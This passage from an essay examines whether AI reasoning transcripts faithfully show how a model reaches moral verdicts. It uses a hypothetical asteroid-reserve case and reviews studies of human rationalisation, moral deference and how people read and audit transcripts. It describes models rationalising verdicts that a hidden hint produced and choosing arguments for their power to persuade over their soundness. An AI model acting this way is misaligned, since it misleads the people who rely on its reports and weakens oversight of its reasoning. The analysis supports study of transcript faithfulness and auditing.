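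None of this work can yet trace a particular verdict to a particular moral premise. The most relevant result comes from outside ethics. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) predicted a model's final answer from its activity before the transcript began, and changed the answer by altering that activity. Researchers could try the same experiment on moral questions, where the model is especially likely to settle on an answer early because the arguments are short.

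### People rationalise too

Defenders of AI moral reasoning can reply that people would fail these tests too. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour as an outsider would, by naming a plausible cause, and that they are right when that cause happens to be the real one.

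In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed a social intuitionist model, in which a moral judgement usually arrives as a quick intuition and the reasoning comes afterwards to support it. His best-known example is a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in secret and with contraception, and come to no harm. Most people called this wrong and gave reasons that the story had already ruled out, such as the risk to a child. They kept their verdict even after their reasons had failed.

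That example is less decisive than it seems. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) found that many participants did not believe the pair would be unharmed. Those participants did have a reason for their verdict, but the interviewer had disallowed it.

The closest human parallel to an unfaithful transcript comes from an experiment that Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg published in 2012. They asked 160 people in Sweden to rate their agreement with moral statements, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements and asked the participants to explain their ratings. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and about half argued clearly for the opposite of what they had first said. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for this failure to notice the change. The participants' arguments could not have produced their original ratings,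 because they supported the opposite position.

Models behave similarly when their choice is random. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a guessing game in which researchers let random sampling pick a model's choice and then left that choice in the conversation. The model kept preferring it about 99% of the time, and its explanations supported whichever choice had come up, even though no reason had led to it. When the researchers supplied both a choice and a reason for it in advance, the model reported the supplied reason.

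The likeness between people and models has limits. Yuan and colleagues point to experiments in which people became more honest under time pressure, so deliberation seems to make people less honest, whereas it seems to make models more so. Dasdan and colleagues, who discuss Haidt's theory, claim no structural analogy between human moral thought and activity in a neural network. People and models can both give false accounts of themselves for different reasons.

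### What the comparison excuses

Given the evidence on humans, it is unreasonable to demand proof that a model's stated reasons caused its verdict before listening to the model, because no moral philosopher or judge could supply that proof either. Haidt thought that people seldom overturn their own intuitions by reasoning alone, but that one person's arguments can change another's intuitions. If he is right, people correct moral errors mainly by reasoning with each other, and a model's rationalisations could contribute to that process as human ones do.

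Comparing a model with people doesn't show that its transcript records how it reached its moral verdict. If people's accounts of their own reasons are unreliable, that is no reason to trust a model's.

People also know more about one another than their stated reasons. A delegate who argues for the reserve has a government, a voting record and perhaps grandchildren, and her colleagues can guess which of these is influencing her. They also share enough of her upbringing to guess at the intuitions behind her argument. The hidden cause of a model's conclusion could be something no human colleague would think of, such as a pattern in the answers that were rewarded during training.

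A hundred delegates who each rationalise a different prejudice have reason to attack one another's arguments, and they will expose some of the errors. But if they all consult the same model, one hidden bias can affect every verdict they receive, even though each verdict comes with a different, fluent argument. Using several models helps only if their errors differ. When the models in Madur's study agreed, it might have been because they had all learned the same textbook answer.

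Finally, an auditor with access to the model can remove the remark about the chairman and run the question fifty more times, whereas no one can return a judge to the state she was in before she heard an inadmissible remark. Because evidence about what caused a verdict is easier to get for a model, it is reasonable to expect more of it.

Institutions that guard against bias rarely rely on asking people whether they were biased. Judges step aside from cases in which they have a stake, and researchers running drug trials arrange not to know which patients received the drug. The equivalent for the asteroid question would be to keep the chairman's opinion out of everything the model receives, so that nobody would need to check the transcript for its influence.

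## Whether a sound argument needs a true history

Hiding the chairman's opinion from the model would seem pointless to someone who thinks only the quality of an argument matters. In logic, an argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Neither condition depends on why the author gave the argument. If the five steps for the asteroid reserve are sound, the international body should hold back a tenth even if the model wrote them to please the chairman.

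### The argument from merit

*Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) holds that rationalisation is probably common among philosophers and does harm, but it also presents the case against worrying about it. The objection is "Who cares why a philosopher has the views she does?", since her colleagues will soon find the faults in her weak arguments, and her strong ones will survive regardless of how she arrived at them. This objection relies on Reichenbach's distinction between discovery and justification.

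Applied to transcripts, the argument runs:

1. How well an argument supports its conclusion depends on whether its premises are true and how strongly they bear on the conclusion.
2. Neither of these depends on what caused the author to give the argument.
3. Whether a transcript is faithful depends on what caused the verdict.
4. So an unfaithful transcript can support its verdict as well as a faithful one.
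5. People deciding whether to accept a verdict need to know only how well the argument supports it.
6. So they do not need to know whether the transcript is faithful.

The first four steps are hard to deny. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Kant argued that servants should not vote, and a reader can see that his argument fails without knowing whether class prejudice led him to it. Good arguments can also overcome strong motives. Schwitzgebel and Ellis point out that Peter Singer has convinced people they should donate most of their wealth, although most of them would presumably have preferred to keep their restaurant meals.

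A person can acquire a good reason for a belief that began as a prejudice. Schwitzgebel and Ellis call this basis shifting. Something similar happens when a delegate checks the five steps and finds them convincing. She then recommends a reserve because of those steps, even if the model recommended it because of the chairman's hint.

The fifth step is the weak point. It is true only for a reader who can judge every premise and inference and who knows that the author has left out nothing important. Few readers of a transcript of moral reasoning meet both conditions.

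### What a reader takes on trust

The delegate can see that the conclusion in favour of some reserve follows from the steps before it. She probably can't tell from her desk how much poor countries would lose or how long a reserve is likely to last. If she relies on the model for either estimate, she has reason to care about its motives. Similarly, a car buyer can accept a salesman's argument that an efficient car saves money and still look up the fuel consumption elsewhere.

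A hidden motive can badly distort a conclusion even when no single claim looks wrong. Schwitzgebel and Ellis point out that someone slightly biased on each of many questions can end up far from where an unbiased person would. Suppose the right size for the reserve is the product of five estimates, such as the number of people who will live later and the share of the reserve that will reach them. If the model makes each estimate 20% too high, the result is 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, times too large, so a reserve that should have been 4% becomes about 10%. A delegate who checked the estimates one by one might find each a little generous but within the range that experts consider reasonable.

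She also has to trust that the argument is complete, because new considerations can defeat a moral argument, unlike a mathematical proof. The fourth step is that one ought to give a large benefit when doing so takes little sacrifice. That is plausible until someone points out that a third party already has a claim to the resources. If the model considered this exception but dropped it because it counted against the desired conclusion, the delegate could examine all five steps and never learn of it. A faithful transcript wouldn't guarantee that the model had thought of every exception, but it would include any that the model had considered and that affected the verdict.

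Rationalisation also makes criticism less effective. According to Schwitzgebel and Ellis, when someone gives her real reasons for a belief, a critic can attack both the belief and her grounds for it. A critic who has no idea whether the stock market will rise tomorrow can still know that a prediction on television is a poor reason to think it will. If someone's stated grounds are not her real ones, refuting them changes nothing, because she will look for others. Similarly, if a delegate disproved the claim that people now would lose little, the model might defend the same tenth with an argument from stewardship.

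If the delegate uses the transcript once, as a source of arguments for her decision about the reserve, a defender of the argument from merit could rightly answer that it doesn't matter to her whether the model changes its mind. But if the body plans to send objections back to the model and adopt its revised verdict, those objections need to affect whatever produced the original verdict.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest two questions for diagnosing rationalisation. Would the person have been as confident if the stated justifications had not been available? Would she have found them sufficient if she had not already preferred the conclusion? With a model, an auditor can test the first by deleting a step from its reasoning and the second by removing the hint. Neither test is conclusive, since a biased author may still find an argument that an unbiased one would have accepted.

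### Arguments chosen because they persuade

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI and philosophy, worries more generally that AI systems will by default merely optimise their output to persuade people instead of doing philosophy correctly. Humans have a record of philosophical progress, and he saw no comparable record for AI. Even if AI systems built one up, he would want some assurance that they were doing philosophy correctly.

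Even a reader who judges arguments on their merits can be misled, because all readers make mistakes and an author who can predict those mistakes can choose arguments that exploit them. Suppose a delegate accepts 90% of the sound arguments she reads and 10% of the flawed ones, and that before reading the model's argument she thinks it is equally likely to be sound or flawed. If the model sends her the first argument it writes and she finds it convincing, she can be 90% confident that it is sound.

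Now suppose that the model writes 20 arguments for its verdict, predicts her reaction to each, and sends one that will convince her. If all 20 are flawed, and each independently has a 10% chance of fooling her, the chance that at least one will convince her is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If all 20 are sound, at least one is practically certain to convince her. Since she will probably be convinced either way, her confidence that the argument is sound should rise only from 50% to 53%. She has read just as carefully as before, but her agreement is now almost worthless as evidence because of how the model chose the argument.

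More careful checking can make up for much of this. If she accepted only 1% of flawed arguments, the same selection would lower her confidence from 99% to about 85%, and a reader who never accepted a flawed argument could ignore the selection. The argument from merit holds to the extent that the reader's checking is reliable, so it is nearly right for a short proof but much weaker for a long moral argument.

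A capable model would probably be better at this kind of selection. Schwitzgebel and Ellis report that intelligence does little to reduce people's bias towards their own side, and that knowledgeable people have more facts from which to build a convenient case. Models may not share this tendency, but skill at finding arguments can clearly be used to defend a conclusion already reached in some other way.

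Faithful transcripts would help if the model selected arguments for their persuasiveness while it reasoned, because they would record the discarded drafts and the guesses about the reader. They would help less if the selection happened in training. A developer that rewarded arguments people liked could produce a model that reasons, in some sense sincerely, in whatever way people find persuasive. No single transcript would show this, because the selection took place before the model read the question.

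In *Legitimate Deliberation*, Abram Demski asks what would make it reasonable to trust an AI's conclusions, rather than accept them only because the AI is superhumanly persuasive. He thinks an AI that maximised people's endorsement would probably exploit some flaw in the rules of thumb they use to decide what to endorse. His list of features that make reasoning trustworthy includes valid logic and credible assumptions, which a reader can look for in the text, and the absence of motivated thinking, which depends on how the argument was produced.

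Demski allows that motivated reasoning can be acceptable if the author tries equally hard to prove and disprove the conclusion, then takes both sides into account. Courts work roughly this way, with opposing lawyers each picking persuasive arguments. A delegate could ask the model for the best case against any reserve. If she found it as convincing as the case for one, she would have learned something about the model's skill but very little about asteroids. Schwitzgebel and Ellis accept that a community can benefit from passionate advocates of many views, but they doubt this is enough when the advocates' biases all favour the same conclusion.

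### Premises that rest on intuition

The first and fourth steps of the reserve argument are moral premises, and a reader checks them mainly by considering whether they seem right, perhaps with the help of examples, which can change what seems right. An author might introduce the premise that later people count equally by describing villagers whose grandparents used up the water. Another might begin with a family that goes hungry to leave a fortune to distant descendants. Both examples are fair, but the first makes the premise seem more plausible and the second makes it seem less so.

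Philosophical training doesn't seem to protect readers from such effects. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, then asked which general principles they endorsed. Schwitzgebel and Ellis report that the order and wording of the dilemmas influenced the philosophers' judgements as much as everyone else's. The philosophers were also at least as likely as the others to endorse principles that made their manipulated judgements look consistent.

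The argument from merit faces a serious difficulty, because a delegate may believe she is testing a premise against her own intuitions when the text has already altered them. She may then adopt a general principle that fits her altered intuitions and apply it to other questions.

Faithfulness is only a partial remedy. A model that was honestly trying to work out the answer could put the village first by accident, with the same effect on the reader. But an honest model's accidental choices of order should favour different sides on different questions, whereas the choices of a model aiming for a particular verdict would all favour that verdict. The body could test for the effect directly by giving half the delegates the examples in one order and half in the other. If support for the premise depended heavily on the order, the delegates' agreement would be weak evidence that the premise is true.

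A faithful transcript can also contain a premise with a bad history. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine Dana, who receives a $20 note in her change instead of a $1 note and talks herself into keeping it. Later she sees someone else keep extra change and infers that this must be all right too. Her second inference is honest, but it depends on the earlier rationalisation. Similarly, a model's verdict might really depend on the premise that resources belong to whoever reaches them first, while the model holds that premise only because a developer rewarded answers that mining companies liked. A test that changed the premise would show that the transcript was faithful, but it would not reveal how the model came to hold the premise.

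### Reasons from a source nobody trusts

People can accept these replies and still consider arguments from a source they distrust. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, distinguish deferring to a source from what they call inspiration, where the source prompts someone to see a point for herself. In one of their examples, a man can tell his friend that it is raining, or point at the window so that the friend can see the rain. In another, a biologist's colleague jokes, as he always does, that she has got her statistics wrong, and she thinks back over her draft and finds a real mistake. The colleague didn't know about the mistake or mean what he said, but she still learned something because she relied on her own ability to check.

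On this view, people can learn moral truths from a model even if it isn't sincere or has no beliefs at all. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) makes the same point about people we have no reason to trust. If a notorious liar gives someone a reason they can see is good, it is rational for them to change their mind.

The biologist could check because the statistics were her own. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai acknowledge that what people can learn in this way depends on their patience, knowledge and abilities. So the view supports the argument from merit only for the parts of a transcript that a reader can evaluate. Readers also find it hard to know whether they see the point themselves or are relying on the source. Landes, Francis and Everett note that people often do some of both. In their experiments, good reasons did not make a model's moral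 advice more persuasive than no reasons.

### What is odd about taking a moral claim on trust

A delegate who accepts the verdict without being able to check the argument is engaging in moral deference. Sarah McGrath posed the best-known problem about it in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009). Davia and Palmira illustrate the problem with two cases in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*. Luc believes that Tartu is in Estonia because someone who knows geography told him, which seems unobjectionable. John believes that eating meat is permissible purely because Stephanie, whom he regards as a moral expert, told him, and this seems wrong. If there are moral facts that some people know better than others, it is puzzling that the two cases seem so different.

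The puzzle concerns pure deference, where the expert's only advantage is better moral judgement. It doesn't arise if John asks Stephanie which charity saves the most lives per dollar, since that is a factual question, or if he asks her to suggest a mark for a disruptive student's paper because he is too annoyed to be fair. A transcript is useful even to a reader who cannot follow all of it, because it can separate factual claims from moral ones. The delegate might then defer to the model on how long reserves last and how much one would cost, but decide for herself whether later people count equally, whereas with only the verdict she would have to defer on everything.

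McGrath (2023) argues that moral deference can be reasonable and can give people knowledge, but still falls short in two ways. Someone who has merely deferred cannot give the reasons people expect from anyone who holds a moral view, or achieve the ideal of doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right. McGrath describes the problem using David Enoch's distinction between transparent and opaque evidence. An expert's bare statement that an act is wrong is opaque, because it doesn't reveal what makes the act wrong.

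A transcript could remedy both shortcomings if it gives the right reasons and the delegate understands them, whether or not they were the model's own. But if she can only repeat the five steps, then when her voters question her she can recite the reasons but doesn't understand them. McGrath has a separate concern about how anyone could identify a moral expert.

Alison Hills gives the fullest account of what deference leaves out. She first defended it in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), and *Moral Testimony* (2013) summarises it as a set of six abilities. To understand why a reserve is right, the delegate must be correct that it is right and about why. She must also be able to follow someone else's explanation, explain it in her own words, work out the conclusion from the reason, and work out the reason from the conclusion. The fifth and sixth abilities are to make those same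 two inferences in similar but different cases, such as fish stocks, which, unlike asteroids, replenish themselves.

People usually have to acquire these abilities by practice, so they can't be passed on by testimony alone. Hills values them partly because they help people judge new cases and partly for their role in what she calls morally worthy action, which is right action for the right reasons. In her view, a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody told him to does the right thing, but his action lacks moral worth. Julia Markovits disagrees, arguing that a patient who takes medicine on a doctor's advice acts for a good reason, and that someone who acts on moral advice can too.

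On Hills's account, a delegate who follows the explanation in a transcript exercises one of the six abilities. To develop the others, she would have to do more, such as predict the verdict for fish stocks before asking the model. Again, the transcript doesn't need to be faithful, just as a teacher can help students understand an argument the teacher finds unconvincing. Paulina Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, objects that Hills leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. If Sliwa is right, a delegate who has never been poor might not fully understand what a tenth would cost a poor country, even after reading a perfect argument.

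Hills allows that deferring is sometimes acceptable. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. Jones thinks that when women he knew said a man was sexist, Peter should have believed them, even if he could not see why. People dividing resources between themselves and the unborn may be in a similar position, since they have an interest in keeping more. That is some reason to consult a model, although one trained on what living people have written may share their bias.

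### When deferring reduces the risk of doing wrong

Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, goes further and argues that people have a moral duty to minimise their risk of acting wrongly, at least when other things are equal. If a moral expert is more likely to be right, deferring to her can be admirable and even obligatory. Enoch agrees that there is something "fishy" about moral deference, but he connects the unease with the emotions that usually accompany moral judgements and respond to what is good or bad about the particular case. Gopal Sreenivasan, in *A plea for moral deference*, doesn't accept that anything is wrong with moral deference.

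Suppose a delegate answers 60% of yes-or-no moral questions correctly and a model answers 80% correctly, with independent errors. Deferring to the model changes her vote only when they disagree. The model is right and she is wrong in 32% of cases (0.8 × 0.4), and she is right and the model is wrong in 12% (0.6 × 0.2). So when they disagree, the model is right about 73% of the time, and by Enoch's reasoning she should vote with it unless something else counts against doing so. If she refused because she values thinking for herself, she would impose the extra risk of error on other people, including everyone who might have needed the reserve.

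This argument doesn't require her to understand anything, but it does depend on the 80% figure, which a transcript could help to establish only if it were faithful. If a faithful transcript shows the model weighing objections well and making careful estimates, that is evidence, though from a small sample, that its process should also do well on other questions. If the steps are a rationalisation, they are evidence only that the model writes good arguments, which it might do equally well for a false verdict.

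So faithfulness matters for the reliability Enoch's argument depends on, but hardly at all for the understanding McGrath and Hills want. Davia and Palmira's solution to the puzzle also concerns reliability. They think pure moral deference seems suspicious because it resembles deferring to a peer, who is no better placed than oneself to know the answer. If so, the delegate needs evidence that the model is better placed than she is, which a transcript doesn't provide just by sounding wise.

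### Four positions a delegate could be in

The table shows the extreme cases. In practice, a delegate may be able to check only some steps, and she will rarely know for certain whether the transcript is faithful.

| | The transcript is faithful | The transcript is not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| **She can check the argument** | She tests the estimates against data, looks for missing objections and finds the moral premises convincing. Experiments show that changing the steps changes the verdict. Her acceptance rests on the argument. The faithful record also gives her some evidence about the model's reliability on the next question. | The hint about the chairman fixed the verdict, but the five steps and the calculation survive all her checks. Her acceptance rests on the argument alone. She has no reason to trust the model's next verdict and extra reason to look for what it left out of this one.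 |
| **She cannot check the argument** | The figure of a tenth comes from hundreds of pages that she cannot follow, though experiments show that those pages produced it. Her acceptance rests on the model's reliability. She can worry less about an undisclosed motive in this run, but not about honest mistakes or biases from training. | The hint fixed the verdict, and the hundreds of pages only decorate it. Nothing in the transcript gives her a reason to accept a tenth. Her acceptance could rest only on separate evidence that the model's verdicts tend to be right even when its stated reasons did not produce them. |

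## What people can read and what they take from it

A delegate can check an argument only if she can follow it. Most transcripts consist of ordinary sentences, but a reader can understand every sentence and still misjudge how the sentences are connected.

### Tracing one step to another

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentence of a transcript influenced a later one. They used 30 transcripts in which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solved simple arithmetic problems. To find the real influences, they deleted one sentence, kept the others, and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence.

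Eighty people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed a transcript up to a certain sentence and asked which of four earlier sentences had influenced that sentence. As a hint, readers saw how the model would have continued without the correct one. They answered 29% correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and everyone scored below 50%. Scientific training, experience with AI and extra time made no measurable difference. On the 25 questions where at least half the readers agreed, the popular answer was right only 40% of the time.

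One problem was about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the sentence that influenced this was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A reader would naturally trace it to an earlier sentence that gave the length of a sprint, but deleting that sentence made no difference, presumably because the model could still get the number from the question.

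The example also suggests a limit of the test. Deleting the "Hmm" changed the next sentence, but the problem was so easy that the model would almost certainly have reached the same total. A reader who traced the 60 metres to the sentence that stated it had understood the argument. The experiment therefore shows that people are bad at predicting a model's behaviour from its text. This matters to a delegate who wants to know whether a transcript is faithful, but much less to one who only wants to know whether the argument is good.

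It is unclear how far the result applies to moral transcripts. They should be harder to judge, because several premises may support the same step, whereas readers of arithmetic know what each step logically depends on. But the arithmetic models could find every number in the question, so deleting a sentence often left the answer unchanged when a reader would expect it to change. A moral transcript contains more considerations that the model raised itself, such as another party's prior claim to the asteroid belt, and the text might be a better guide to their influence. Accuracy also varied between models, from 21% for Qwen to 38% for DeepSeek. Levy and colleagues are probably right to expect the same problem in other domains, but 29% shouldn't be taken as an estimate for moral text.

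### Telling which steps mattered

An auditor mainly wants to know which steps affected the verdict. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* measured this in mathematics by stopping a transcript after each step and having the model finish it 50 times. The researchers called a step consequential if it clearly changed the chance of reaching the original answer by more than 10 percentage points.

In one geometry transcript, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The two remarks look about equally important. The first, a vague suspicion about how it had set up the problem, had no effect. The second mentioned the coordinates of a particular point and raised the chance of the model's eventual answer from about 52% to 94%.

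Only about 2% of the steps in the transcripts used for the main test were consequential. The researchers asked AI models, not people, to identify these steps from the text, and even the best untrained judge scored only about a ninth of the highest score the measurement noise allowed. Judges trained for the task did better on transcripts that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps they rated most important, 55–60% were consequential, compared with only 8–16% for transcripts that ended in a right answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) used a different measure and similarly found that the steps a model needed could be distinguished by its internal activity, but not accurately by the text alone.

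The argument may still depend on the other 98% of steps. Writing a point in one sentence doesn't change how likely each answer is if the model would have made that point anyway, in the same sentence or the next.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also includes a small moral experiment that resembles the asteroid case. The researchers gave a model with 1.7 billion parameters 100 anecdotes whose narrators most people thought were in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its transcripts contained at least one consequential step. When the model was given a hint that the narrator was not in the wrong, that fell to 15%, and the share of verdicts agreeing with the hint rose from 37% to 95%. So most of the transcripts written with the hint contained no step that decided the verdict for an auditor to find. A much larger model might behave differently.

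People do better at spotting mistakes, at least in short texts. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted single errors in GPT-5 solutions of about four steps. Readers located 95.5% of the errors when the solution was a plain series of steps. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that longer transcripts were repetitive and poorly organised, and had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the model went back to correct itself. Some concentrated on checking the initial plan and others on key assumptions, and several looked up claims elsewhere.

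### Whether reasons change readers' minds

A delegate who understands an argument may still accept its conclusion for some other reason. Landes and colleagues ran three studies in the UK on why people change their moral judgements after reading a model's advice. The studies used everyday dilemmas, including one in which someone agrees to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds an online buyer who will pay $300. Participants marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic.

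In the first study, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a doctorate. Answers were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after altruistic advice. People rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the advice was about equally persuasive with either attribution.

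In the second study, 490 people consulted a live model before it advised them on a dilemma. The researchers had instructed it to give useless answers to half of them. It told one person, whose teammates were not doing their share of the work, to try daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. People who got useless answers rated the model about 71 points out of 100 lower than people who got sensible ones. But when the model then gave both groups the same advice on the dilemma, they did not differ significantly in how far they followed it. Across all groups, participants' own answers moved by an average of 18.5 points.

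In the third study, a model recommended the selfish option to 663 people and supported it with either good reasons, a neutral restatement of the dilemma, or absurd reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and resent a low price.

| Support for the recommendation | Average shift towards the selfish option |
|---|---|
| Good reasons | About 10 points |
| No reasons, only a restatement | 7 points |
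| Absurd reasons | 7 points in the opposite direction |

The kind of support accounted for about 10% of the variation in how much people changed their views, mostly because of the absurd reasons. Advice with good reasons was not significantly more persuasive than advice with none. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it if nothing looks wrong. They also describe a 2026 study by Krügel and colleagues, in which adding a short justification to ChatGPT's advice on a life-and-death dilemma made it no more persuasive.

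This result is less conclusive than it sounds, though it is worrying for anyone who hopes that publishing reasons will make people think. The study was too small to reliably detect a three-point advantage for good reasons. The restatement also gave readers the main reason to sell to the stranger, because it mentioned his $300 offer. The study shows that spelling out familiar considerations adds little. A transcript about the asteroid belt might raise considerations new to the delegates, which could have more effect. The reversal after absurd reasons also needs confirmation, because the researchers had not registered it as a prediction.

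Participants' accounts of what had changed their views were unreliable. Those who read good reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink, but their views did not change significantly more than those of participants who read none. If the international body asked its delegates whether the argument or the recommendation had convinced them, it could not rely on their answers.

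Reviewers of AI agents seem to use a similar shortcut. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), six participants said they had accepted a wrong result because the process behind it seemed reasonable.

### How people rate AI moral advice

Readers who defer in this way would be safer if advice that seemed good usually was good. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder, they rated the model's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, with no significant difference in nuance. In an earlier study in the same paper, a GPT model's moral explanations were rated slightly higher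 than those of ordinary people.

The raters had no answer key, so these scores measure how the advice struck them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such findings should be treated with caution because the column's questions are so difficult. Writing style may account for some of the preference. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people, without telling them which were which. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the model's good ratings to its style and notes that the human answers came from undergraduates.

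Appiah is a much stronger opponent than an undergraduate, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models would probably get even better ratings. But a high rating doesn't distinguish a sound verdict from a well-written mistake, since the public may find nearly everything a model writes about ethics thoughtful.

### Publishing transcripts to a lay public

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how transcripts affect readers who cannot check an answer themselves. They gave hard science and mathematics problems to people who had finished high school but probably couldn't solve them. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for judging correctly. Each group had 25 people.

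| What readers saw besides the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Raw transcript | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the transcript | 66% | 51% |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer, written afterwards | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that transcripts make people accept answers, right or wrong. Their figures support this for one-sided arguments but not for raw transcripts, which made people more likely to accept right answers and no more likely to accept wrong ones. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so differences of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that readers in every group accepted about half of the wrong answers.

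In 57% of cases, readers said the raw transcript helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 83% for the one-sided arguments written afterwards. A different model wrote those arguments without any information about how the answer was reached, so people may find a rationalisation more helpful than the actual record. When readers found a transcript helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, though only half the answers were right.

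A lay public would probably notice if a transcript justified the asteroid reserve with fortune-telling, but probably not if the model had underestimated what a tenth would cost poor countries, because a wrong estimate looks much like a right one. As with scientific papers, publication would protect the public mainly by reaching the few readers who know enough to object, such as an economist who works on mining revenue. That is a good reason to publish, but it doesn't justify treating public approval of the transcript as evidence that the verdict is right.

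The experiments also suggest how to present a transcript. Since a recommendation alone can sway people, the body could have delegates record what they think of each premise before they see the verdict. It could also print the best case against the reserve next to the case for it. In Palod and colleagues' study, people shown both sides accepted wrong answers least often, though that difference may be due to chance.

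People may keep relying on a model even when they trust it less. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in a model's answer to evidence from research papers. Its 26 users said they trusted the model less than with an ordinary interface, but they did not rely on it significantly less.

### How much there is to read

All these experiments used texts that a person could finish in one sitting. Brysbaert (2019) reviewed 190 studies with 18,573 participants in *How many words do we read per minute?* and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, with four tokens to every three words, reading times would be as follows.

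| Record | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5's average reasoning about one of Madur's moral scenarios | 2,000 | 8 minutes |
| Transcript of 20,000 tokens | 15,000 | 1 hour |
| Million-word record | 1,000,000 | 70 hours |
| Billion-word record | 1,000,000,000 | 70,000 hours |

Reading for 70,000 hours would take one person 35 years at 2,000 hours a year, and checking would take far longer. Participants in Levy and colleagues' study spent an average of 52 seconds on each question about a short arithmetic transcript and still got most of the questions wrong.

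A billion words is a realistic amount for a team of agents. *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, published in November 2026 by a developer account called rulestack, describes a single request that kept a group of agents busy for 23 hours. If every token were new text, the total would be about 2.7 billion words, or 94 working years of reading. But such totals normally count the same text again each time an agent rereads it. If only 1% of the tokens were new text, which is a guess, the record would be about 27 million words, which one person could read in slightly less than a working year.

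According to Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra tied for first place in its ranking of coding agents while using the fewest tokens of any agent ranked. Shorter transcripts would help auditors if they were as informative, but OpenAI found Astra's transcripts less useful for monitoring than those of earlier models. A short transcript can mean that the model needed less reasoning or that it left more of its reasoning unwritten.

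### Reading a sample

Suppose the agents who worked on the asteroid question leave a record of 100,000 passages of 100 words each. One person would need about 700 hours, or four months of full-time work, to read it all. She could instead read a random sample.

If one passage in 1,000 is flawed, a reader who checks 3,000 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one flawed passage (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰), assuming she recognises every flaw she sees. The reading takes only about 21 hours. But the *BMJ*'s reviewers found about 30% of the major errors planted in a paper. At that rate, her chance would fall to 59%, and she would have to read about 10,000 passages to get it back to 95%.

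Sampling works much less well when the conclusion depends on one passage. If a record of 100,000 passages contains a single decisive flaw, a reader who samples 1,000 of them has a 1% chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, she would have to read 95,000.

Moral verdicts often depend on a single point. If somebody already has a valid claim to the asteroid belt and the model dismissed it in one careless paragraph, the verdict may be wrong even if the other 99,999 passages are sound. A clean sample would show that the agents usually worked carefully, but it would provide very little evidence about that paragraph.

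An auditor would do better to start with the passages that affected the verdict. Readers can't reliably recognise these by eye, but experiments can narrow the search. She could run the model 50 times from each of 100 evenly spaced points, then look more closely wherever the chance of the verdict being a tenth changed sharply between neighbouring points. The first step would take 5,000 runs, compared with five million to test all 100,000 passages. This method requires access to the model, and it would miss a flawed premise that the reasoning relied on from the start.

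### Summaries and argument maps

Most people will read something shorter than the full transcript. At Brysbaert's estimate of average reading speed, 238 words per minute, a 15,000-word transcript takes about an hour to read and a 150-word summary takes about 40 seconds. But when companies show only the summary, readers cannot check what it left out.

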